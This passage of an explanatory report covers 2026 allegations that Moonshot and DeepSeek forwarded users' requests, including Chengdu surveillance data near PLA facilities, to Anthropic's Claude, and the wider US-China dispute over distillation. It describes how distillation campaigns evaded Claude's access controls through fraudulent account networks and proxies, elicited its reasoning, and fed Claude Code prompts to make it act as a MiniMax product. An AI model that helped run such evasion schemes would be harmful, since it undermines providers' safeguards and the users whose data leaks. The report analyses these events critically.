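# Military-facility data allegedly forwarded to Claude by Moonshot and DeepSeek, and China's investigation of the two companies

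## What happened, and who is involved?

On 10 September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused two Chinese competitors, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of passing some of their users' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, and showing the users Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. The accusation appeared in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long report on the abuse of Anthropic's products. In one example involving Moonshot, a user whom Anthropic thinks is likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had loaded video from hundreds of surveillance cameras in the city of Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities, into what the user took to be a Moonshot model. On 22 September The Information published *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cited unnamed people with knowledge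 of the matter as saying that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), was investigating both companies.

### The companies and the regulator

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of language models that includes Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It does not sell Claude in China, and *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if firms headquartered in an unsupported region such as China own more than half of them (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A year later, the CAC reportedly had a similar concern about data held by an American company.

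Two large Chinese technology companies, Ant Financial and ByteDance, have accessed Claude despite the ban, through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore or virtual private networks, according to Financial Times reporting that The Decoder summarised in *Claude Code's complicated China problem*.

Anthropic competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek, the companies it accuses of forwarding the data. If its account is right, the data also ended up on its own servers. Most of what the public knows about the alleged forwarding comes from Anthropic, which is reason enough to attribute each claim to it.

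Moonshot AI is a Chinese start-up that makes the Kimi models. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reported that its Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American systems, although the company has comparatively little computing power. The model is open source, so anyone may download it, and it became popular worldwide. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reported that the company has also applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Before September, the US government was already investigating whether Moonshot had improperly used the outputs of Fable, a more advanced Anthropic model, to build K3, according to Li (2026) in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*.

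DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose parent is High-Flyer, is the better known of the two. It shook financial markets in early 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. Much of the shock was about cost. TechRadar described DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as rivals to ChatGPT that needed far less money and computing power.

The CAC licenses AI services for the Chinese market, polices data leaving the country and can order a company to withdraw a product. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that it does not need a court to do so. When Stan wrote, on the day the story broke, the CAC had not decided on a penalty and neither company had commented publicly.

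Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad), MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

### How software reaches a model

Most people use a language model through a chat window, but software uses it through an application programming interface (API). A program sends text to the provider's servers with a key, a secret string that identifies the paying account, and receives the model's answer. A shop can build a customer-service assistant this way without owning a model, and its customers usually cannot tell from the replies alone whose model wrote them.

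Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek did something similar, except that their users had asked for a Kimi or DeepSeek model by name. This report calls the practice forwarding, which means that a company sends a user's live request to another company's model and presents the answer to the user as its own.

Anthropic counts traffic in exchanges, each made up of one request to a model and its answer. This does not measure the number of people or the amount of data involved. A programmer who leaves a model to repair software may generate dozens of exchanges in an afternoon, and a single request can hold one line of text or a whole file of company records. A count in the millions is therefore a rough measure of how heavily someone used Claude, but gives very little indication of how much sensitive material the requests contained.

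Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, so a Chinese company that wants to use Claude in quantity usually needs a proxy service, which resells access to a model through its own accounts. Anthropic also calls such a service a "transfer station". The service forwards the buyer's requests under one of its many accounts and returns the answers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic described one network that ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and spread requests across different API keys and cloud providers. Such networks are hard to shut down because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. They also mix the traffic of unrelated customers, which makes it harder to work out who is behind a given request. Anthropic adds that some operators save the exchanges they relay and sell them.

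### Distillation, ordinary and "illicit"

People buy those saved exchanges for distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student.

For example, the teacher might be asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 9.40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. It writes out its working, in which 20 minutes bring the time to 10.00 and the remaining 65 bring it to 11.05. The student's developer saves the question and the working as a pair. Training then adjusts the student's internal numbers slightly, making it more likely to produce the same working for that question. One pair changes almost nothing, but after a great many, about trains, tax forms and broken computer programs, the student begins to handle questions that were never in the collection, because it has learned part of the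 teacher's method. The working is more useful to the developer than the answer alone, which is why several of the campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted Claude's step-by-step reasoning.

Distillation is not improper in itself. A company with a large, expensive model often wants a smaller, cheaper one for routine work, and distilling the large model is a quick way to get it. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method and says leading AI companies routinely use it on their own models. A company that does this owns both models, so it needs no one else's permission.

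Anthropic uses the narrower term "illicit distillation" for a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another model without authorisation. It says such campaigns typically depend on fraud, using networks of fake accounts that rely on stolen credit cards, login credentials and API keys. Anthropic objects that a competitor can quickly and cheaply gain capabilities that would otherwise take long and costly development, and that the new model does not inherit the original's safeguards against misuse.

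"Illicit" access to Claude is not necessarily illegal. Chinese companies' use of relays and overseas accounts to reach Claude breaches Anthropic's terms of service but reportedly breaks neither American nor Chinese law, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. The newspaper's remark covers only access to Claude, not stolen credit cards or what a company does with its users' data once it has access.

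### The copying complaint and the leak complaint

Two different grievances run through the affair, and it is easy to blend them.

The copying complaint is that Chinese companies copied models made by Anthropic and other American developers. They allegedly took the models' answers, which went from the United States to China. American officials have pursued this complaint since the spring. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory about it with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

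The leak complaint is that data in Chinese users' requests went to an American company. The injured parties are the users and, in the military example, arguably the Chinese state. The CAC is reportedly investigating this complaint. *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of the Western reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the Chinese government's concern as the possible exposure of sensitive military, police and corporate data to the American side.

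Forwarding a user's request to Claude can both leak the user's data and allow the forwarding company to copy Claude. Suppose a user uploads a document to Kimi and Moonshot sends it on to Claude. The document has leaked once Anthropic receives it, whatever Moonshot does next. If Moonshot shows the user Claude's answer, keeps a copy and trains a later Kimi model on it, Moonshot has also copied Claude. Either can happen alone. A developer can distil Claude without exposing any customers if it writes all the questions itself. A company that forwards customers' requests and discards the answers exposes those customers but copies nothing.

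Anthropic attributes the most copying by volume to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, compared with over 23 million for Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Yet Alibaba is not the focus of the Chinese investigation, Stan noted. Anthropic's description of the Alibaba campaign mentions no customer data, so a regulator concerned with leaks would have less to investigate there.

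The large totals also do not show the size of the leak. Anthropic separately reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, but does not say how many of the 23 million were forwarded customer requests.

In the case descriptions, Anthropic alleges live forwarding only by Moonshot and DeepSeek, but some news accounts, including Stan's, have said that it accused all seven companies of relaying customer requests through Claude. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved its users' finished conversations and later sent them to Claude to make training data, a practice called replay here. Replay also gives Anthropic users' data, but the users received their answers from the model they had chosen.

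Sputnik reported that on 9 September Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, credited China's AI progress to scientific self-reliance and open cooperation and asked the United States not to smear the country with false accusations. Mao was responding to the complaint about copying. Anthropic published its claims about forwarded user data a day later, so Mao was not denying them.

### Timeline, February to December 2026

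- 12 February: OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling American models in a memo to a US House committee, the Taipei Times (2026) reports.
- 23 February: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- April: White House science adviser Michael Kratsios singles out China in a memo on foreign distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, a security association.
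- Before a Trump–Xi meeting planned for May: the State Department tells its diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments, in a cable that mentions DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar reports.
- June: Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, a date given in Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.
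- 22 July: the US government accuses Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in an incident database.
- Early September: the Chinese outlet LatePost reports Moonshot's confidential application for a Hong Kong listing.
- 8 September: the NSA, the FBI and CISA name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in their advisory, which WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises.
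- 9 September: China's foreign ministry rejects the American accusations.
- 10 September: Anthropic publishes its report, with the claims about forwarded user data.
- 22 September: The Information reports the CAC's investigation of Moonshot and DeepSeek.
- Early December: no finding or penalty from the investigation has become public.

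## What was the American complaint before the data claim?

From February to early September 2026, American companies and officials complained about what Chinese developers were taking from American models. The dispute did not yet cover data that those developers' requests might send to the United States.

### The February disclosures

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, complained first. In its memo of 12 February to the House Select Committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, the Taipei Times reported. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect answers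 from OpenAI's models systematically.

FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, linked the memo to US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The brief treated distillation as a way around those restrictions because it makes a model cheaper to train.

Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic published its own accusation. It said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges.

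| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | How Anthropic says it traced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe wording | metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | use of software tools, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, image understanding | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
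| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of software tools | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Metadata is the information that accompanies a request other than its text, such as its time and origin. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek for less than 1%.

DeepSeek's campaign was small, but Anthropic described its methods in some detail. Some requests asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked examples in bulk. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Grades are useful in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers to a question and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek also asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought this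 was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A single request of this kind looks innocent, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Such prompts don't have to contain any customer's documents, so the February disclosure gave Kimi and DeepSeek users little reason to worry about their own data.

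### From company complaint to government policy

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, which Fudan University in Shanghai later analysed. Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of hiding behind proxy accounts and "jailbreaking" models, or tricking them into ignoring their restrictions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reported that he also argued that a distilled model could match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that its maker could deliberately remove the safeguards.

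PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander". The magazine guessed that Anthropic, then in talks with the White House, was at least partly responsible for the government's interest. Anthropic had openly asked policymakers for help in February, so it could have prompted that interest without lobbying in secret.

Also in April, the chairs of two House committees opened a joint investigation into distillation by Chinese labs and the use of Chinese models in American products, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

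Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, this was far more than the combined total for the three companies it accused in February. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

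### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), in mid-July. According to Quartz (2026), Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 outperformed it overall.

On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models and could "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist" of American intellectual property.

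Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. According to CyberScoop, he also did not explain how the government knew. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They argued that a model's output is not under copyright, so distilling it is not theft of intellectual property.

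Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the timing in the American account. Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so by his reckoning the account implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in a record 15 days.

Xian's argument is evidence against Moonshot having trained K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, because two weeks is far too short for a model of that size. But developers usually do most of the training first and add examples from a stronger model near the end, which can take much less time. Moonshot may also have had longer than two weeks. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates restrictions on Fable 5 to 12 June, so some people could apparently use it before 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable data late in K3's training, though the dates do not show that it did.

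China's Commerce Ministry adopted the timing argument on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), its spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also said that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement, noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

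### The advisory of 8 September

The US government's most detailed version of the complaint is a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies believed distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

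The agencies were more specific about Moonshot than Kratsios had been. They wrote that the company had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3 and had used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train K2, the model before K3. They also listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled. Their passage on the company includes no account records or sample requests that an outsider could check.

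Some entries in the lists are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but their dates would still be wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The central charge could still be true, but these problems are a reason not to treat every entry as established.

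The agencies also alleged that MiniMax had used Claude Code for its own software development and had added instructions to its requests to convince the program that it was a MiniMax product. This somewhat resembles the later claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek presented Claude's answers as their own, but the agencies were describing MiniMax's internal work, not a service to customers.

### Beijing's replies

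Two Chinese ministries replied on 9 September. When an AFP reporter raised the advisory at the foreign ministry's daily briefing, spokesperson Mao Ning talked about self-reliance and open cooperation. Mao asked Washington to act on the understandings between the two presidents and called for more cooperation on AI. The answer did not mention distillation (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026).

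A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called distillation "a neutral technical means" that model companies all over the world use, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson offered talks on AI, but promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

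In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, the spokesperson also objected that the US had issued the announcement through its security agencies, saying this tied the interests of particular companies and investors to national security and interfered in normal business. The spokesperson also complained that certain American AI companies abused their market position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements, and suggested that the accusations served to endorse those terms. The ministry did not name Anthropic, but Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers is one such restriction.

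The ministry was therefore defending Chinese companies' access to American models. It objected to the American ban on Chinese customers and expressed no concern about what Chinese companies might send to those models.

### Is distillation wrongful?

Anthropic, Kratsios and the three agencies all accept that distillation can be legitimate. They object to how the Chinese companies gained and used their access, so the ministry's description of the technique as neutral does not answer their complaint.

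The American case is strongest on how the companies gained access. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false identities deceives the seller, whatever it does with the answers. The ministry's complaint about unfair terms might excuse a breach of the regional restrictions, but it is a poor defence of false identities or stolen payment cards. The ministry also alleges a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese open-source models, but the developers of those models let anyone download them, so nobody needs a fake account to use them.

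The Chinese side has the stronger argument about the evidence, at least for K3. Anthropic can see requests arriving at its own servers, but it cannot see from there which answers Moonshot used in training. Even complete access records would not show how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

American developers also object that their competitors benefit from costly research without paying for it. The NSA, CISA and FBI called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. However, as CyberScoop noted, American developers trained their own models largely on material from the open internet, and critics and several lawsuits allege that they did so almost entirely without consent or compensation. This does not excuse fraud by Chinese companies, but it makes it harder for American developers to argue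 that learning from someone else's work without permission is theft in itself.

Anthropic concluded in its February disclosure that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer that wants better coding has little reason to collect examples of Claude refusing dangerous requests. But Anthropic did not report testing any Kimi or DeepSeek model, and a developer can add safeguards of its own.

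The charge of monopoly has some basis in Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic has consistently supported restrictions on chip exports to China. In February it argued that rapid Chinese progress did not prove the restrictions were failing, because much of that progress depended on copied American capabilities. Anthropic stands to gain if the government accepts this argument and limits its competitors' supply of chips. The Trump administration's position was less sweeping than the ministry suggested. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration defended open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, in the same week that it accused Moonshot.

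### The remedies under discussion

Companies could act on the complaint themselves by banning accounts, but a single account in a large campaign may look ordinary. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, no more than a busy programmer might make. Lawfare described access sellers who produce fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person checks. Their customers include professors, students and software developers as well as companies that distil models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Senate in April that leading companies had had mixed success against misuse in general and had to weigh prevention against easy access to their products (Toner (2026)).

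The three agencies recommended that American companies share information and look for patterns across many accounts. They also suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so the answers would be less useful as training data.

Export controls were another possibility. Anthropic argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips would limit distillation as well as ordinary training. Chip shortages seem to have held DeepSeek back. A separate Lawfare article reported that DeepSeek delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei processors, then returned to Nvidia's. But chip controls do not stop a company from sending questions to Claude, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

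The government could also punish the companies directly. In the April memorandum, quoted by the Indian news site New Kerala, Kratsios promised to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". By July American officials were threatening sanctions, and Quartz mentioned legislation in Congress aimed at Chinese companies that distil American models without permission.

All these remedies would protect American developers, and none gave a Chinese regulator a reason to act against Moonshot or DeepSeek. The alleged victims were foreign competitors, and the Commerce Ministry had publicly called the companies' conduct normal. Penalizing the companies for distillation would have supported an accusation that Beijing called groundless, and the threat of sanctions gave Beijing more reason to defend them. China also limits foreign AI, but neither ministry mentioned those limits on 9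 September. The next day Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' requests to Claude, which would give people in China a grievance against the two companies.

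## What does Anthropic say about military facilities?

Anthropic's claim about Chinese military facilities is three sentences long. It appears in the part of Anthropic's September report that covers Moonshot, in a short list of sensitive material that Moonshot's customers allegedly exposed to Claude by accident. Anthropic makes no such claim about DeepSeek.

### The Chengdu cameras

According to Anthropic, a user opened what they thought was a Kimi model, loaded data about one person from a CCTV archive, and asked the model to work out whether this person was behaving abnormally. The data included "video surveillance from hundreds of cameras" in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province in south-west China. Some of the cameras were outside PLA facilities. Others were outside a major state-owned enterprise, which Anthropic does not name, and institutes affiliated with the China Electronics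 Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned group that makes military electronics.

Anthropic judged that the user was likely affiliated with the PLA, but gives no reasons in its account of the case. "Affiliated" could cover an intelligence officer, a civilian employee or a contractor testing software for the army.

The user asked about a person, not the military facilities. The cameras near military sites were part of a much larger set, and Anthropic does not explain why they were included. The tracked person may have walked past these cameras, which would connect that person with the sites, or the archive may have covered a large part of the city.

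These cameras were outside the facilities. Anthropic does not claim that Claude received building plans, military documents, footage from inside a base or any other secret information about the sites. Anyone walking past could see much of what such a camera records, at least briefly.

A large archive can still reveal things that a passer-by could not easily learn. Footage usually includes the camera's name or number and the time, and the picture shows where the camera points. With footage from several hundred cameras, a reader could begin to map which streets the authorities watch and which they don't, which would help someone who wants to avoid them. A camera that faces a gate for weeks also records when the guards change, when deliveries arrive and which cars come back every morning. It may also capture the faces of people who work there.

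The request could be more revealing than the footage. A reader would learn whom a person with likely PLA ties was following, which the PLA would presumably want to hide from both a foreign intelligence service and the target. A reader might also learn how the surveillance worked, such as how the system recognised one person across cameras and what the user considered abnormal. The tracked person also has a grievance, because a record of their movements allegedly went to a foreign company.

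Another case in Anthropic's report suggests that spies value access to cameras. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, found and exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to access victims' live streams. The Chengdu data came from an archive, so it could not show who is at a gate today. But cameras tend to stay in place, so an old recording can still show what they cover.

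### What is missing from the account

How much the Chengdu data could reveal depends on details that Anthropic left out, starting with the form of the data. "Video surveillance" suggests moving pictures, but a user could also have loaded still frames, or a text log in which recognition software had listed each sighting of the person. Such a log might show the target on camera 114 at 8.12 and on camera 131 six minutes later. A model could look for unusual behaviour in that log without any images.

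Anthropic does not say whether the user sent Claude images, text records or both. A log alone would have revealed the person's movements and perhaps the positions of the cameras, but nothing about guards or deliveries. Pictures could have shown the entrances and the people near them.

Anthropic also does not say how much data there was. Data from hundreds of cameras could mean one frame from each or months of recordings. Anthropic does not identify the sites either. The PLA's Western Theater Command, which covers the border with India, has its headquarters in Chengdu, so some military sites in the city are important. But "PLA facilities" could also include a clinic, a warehouse or a recruiting office.

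Anthropic had good reason to withhold some details. Naming the sites would have exposed them further, and a fuller description might have identified the user or the target. But Anthropic could have stated the form and rough quantity of the data without much risk, which would have helped readers judge how serious the leak was. Its three sentences could describe anything from a table of sightings to a large collection of footage of military entrances.

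### The other examples, company by company

Anthropic gives one more example for Moonshot, three for DeepSeek and a general description for Xiaomi. It introduces the Moonshot and DeepSeek examples as a selection, so it may have seen others.

| Company | Whose data | What allegedly reached Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | a user likely to be affiliated with the PLA | surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu |
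| Moonshot | an engineer building an internal system for a major Chinese state-owned enterprise | internal code and live credentials from several major Chinese companies |
| DeepSeek | an employee of a Chinese technology company | the full specifications, organisational structure and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme |
| DeepSeek | an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry | live credentials for a Russian government database |
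| DeepSeek | engineers building a case-management system for a city police force in China | requests about the system, which included a tool for checking people's movements against police records |
| Xiaomi | hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages | names, contact details, company data and other sensitive information |

Live credentials are passwords or keys that still let a person or program into a computer system. They are more dangerous than the camera data in one respect, because someone who obtains them may be able to log in at once and take far more than the original request contained. But the owner can change a password within minutes of learning about the leak, whereas moving several hundred cameras is slow and expensive.

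The Moonshot engineer was working on a system for one state-owned enterprise, but Anthropic says the credentials in the engineer's requests came from multiple major companies, including high-profile technology companies. One person's requests can therefore harm companies that may never have chosen to use Kimi. A Chinese regulator could reasonably find this example as worrying as the one from Chengdu.

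Only the Russian example among the DeepSeek cases has a military connection. Anthropic says the agency involved is "associated with" the defence ministry and describes the database as a government one, but doesn't say whether the ministry owns it or what it contains. The example gives no information about Chinese military facilities.

The police example is closer to the Chengdu case because both concern tracking people. The engineers' tool used a citizen's national ID number to compare that person's movements with police records. But Anthropic does not say that real police records or ID numbers reached Claude. Engineers can build such a tool with invented test data, although many use real records because those are at hand. Even with invented data, the requests would have shown something about how the police system worked.

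The Xiaomi case concerns replayed conversations with the company's MiMo models. Many of these conversations came from third-party services, commonly used in the United States and Europe, that route requests to different models. But Anthropic had "no indication" that data from US persons was exposed. It gives no example involving the Chinese state.

Anthropic gives a rough number of people whose sensitive data it saw only for Xiaomi, not for Moonshot or DeepSeek. That number is in the hundreds, while Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests, so most of the requests may have contained nothing very sensitive. However, Anthropic doesn't say how thoroughly it looked.

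### How the news changed the claim

Many people learned of these examples from news stories several steps removed from Anthropic's report. The stories' wording matters because the examples apparently influenced the Chinese investigation. In a post that Stan quoted, Jing Yang, one of The Information's two reporters on the story, wrote that the CAC had summoned all seven companies but "quickly zeroed in on" DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples.

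The most common change was to attribute the military data to both companies. The Israeli news site ynet named DeepSeek and Moonshot together in its opening summary and said that some forwarded requests contained information related to military facilities, so a reader would naturally conclude that both had sent such information. Sputnik's reference to military, police and corporate data is fair for the two cases combined, but the Chinese military example came from Moonshot and the police example from DeepSeek.

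The subheading of Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) went further and attributed the exposure of "sensitive military and government data" to Chinese AI laboratories in general. The article itself was more careful, attributing the Chengdu case to Kimi and the Russian credentials to DeepSeek, but it didn't mention that some of the cameras were near military sites.

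Other stories made the data sound more secret than Anthropic had. iMagazine's Polish article *Kradli AI, by dogonić Zachód. Przypadkiem oddali Amerykanom państwowe i wojskowe tajemnice* (2026) said in its headline that the companies had accidentally given the Americans state and military secrets. Its introduction mentioned recordings from "secret" surveillance, and a subheading described the credentials for a Russian government database as passwords to the Russian army. The surveillance of the person in Chengdu was probably secret. But Anthropic described the cameras' locations and the user's question, and did not say that the recordings were classified or contained military secrets.

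Some accounts also blurred which companies had exposed customers. Stan wrote in The Next Web that all seven companies had relayed customer requests. Twelve days earlier, the same outlet's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* had more accurately attributed the silent forwarding to Moonshot. CyberScoop described Alibaba's campaign and then wrote that the outputs came from users "who never knew they were involved", before turning to Moonshot and DeepSeek. That order makes the sentence seem to include Alibaba's customers, whom Anthropic does not mention.

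*DeepSeek і Moonshot AI потрапили під розслідування в Китаї*, published by the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua, shows how errors build up as a story is repeated. It drew on another Ukrainian outlet and cited Gizmodo, which had summarised The Information. Gizmodo's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) described an investigation into whether the companies were routing "user prompts and data" to Claude. Finance.ua said Moonshot and DeepSeek had exposed the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people in a dozen languages, but Anthropic's detailed case study attributes that material to Xiaomi.

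Anthropic is partly to blame for this mistake. In a paragraph before its case studies, it groups DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot together and then mentions the hundreds of users without saying which company's users they were, so someone who read only that paragraph could easily assign them to all three. Anthropic also writes there that the three companies "fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude". This describes Xiaomi's replay well but describes forwarding poorly, because in forwarding Claude writes the original answer.

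Anthropic is also inconsistent about what users knew. It says in its general remarks that laboratories rerouted requests without their users' knowledge or permission. It says in the Moonshot case study that it does not know whether the company notified its customers, but a few lines later it says the engineer had no way of knowing. It says DeepSeek's customers were "likely" unaware. Most news accounts reported only the most definite of these claims.

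In *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) kept Anthropic's doubt about whether Moonshot had told its customers. The article did not mention Chengdu and focused on the engineer's code and credentials, which were more relevant to its readers, Taiwanese businesses choosing an AI service. 林 also distinguished using Claude to answer a customer from using Claude's answers to train another model, which other stories conflated.

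### Thirty-five million exchanges

Stories that conflated these two uses also tended to misread the numbers. Finance.ua presented Anthropic's totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek as counts of conversations between users and the companies' own models. The totals add up to about 35 million exchanges, but that sum is hard to interpret because one total covers three months and the other only 14 days.

Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gave a similar impression by saying that Moonshot and DeepSeek had routed live customer conversations through Claude "rather than running bulk queries". Anthropic, however, describes both kinds of traffic. It says that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests, but also ran a system for extracting Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges and obtained reasoning by "other means".

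ynet, despite its misleading summary, explicitly warned readers that the 35 million were not 35 million user queries. It said that most of the activity Anthropic described was connected with attempts to improve and train the Chinese models.

Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, a little over 1% of its 23 million exchanges. At that rate, it would have forwarded about 2.8 million requests from the beginning of May to the end of July, or 12% of the exchanges. Anthropic does not say whether those ten days were typical, so the true share could be higher or lower.

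The rest of the traffic may also have contained customers' data. When Moonshot sent material from a saved exchange back to Claude to extract its reasoning, the request could have repeated part of what the customer had written. A customer's document might then have reached Anthropic more than once, and a count of exchanges would not show the repetition. Anthropic gives no separate count of forwarded requests for DeepSeek.

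## How would a request to Kimi or DeepSeek reach Claude?

A forwarded request would pass through the computers of at least three companies: the Chinese developer, a proxy service and Anthropic. Anthropic describes the accounts that Moonshot used and what reached its own servers, but says little about the systems in between. Such relays are common, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how they work.

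### The path of one request

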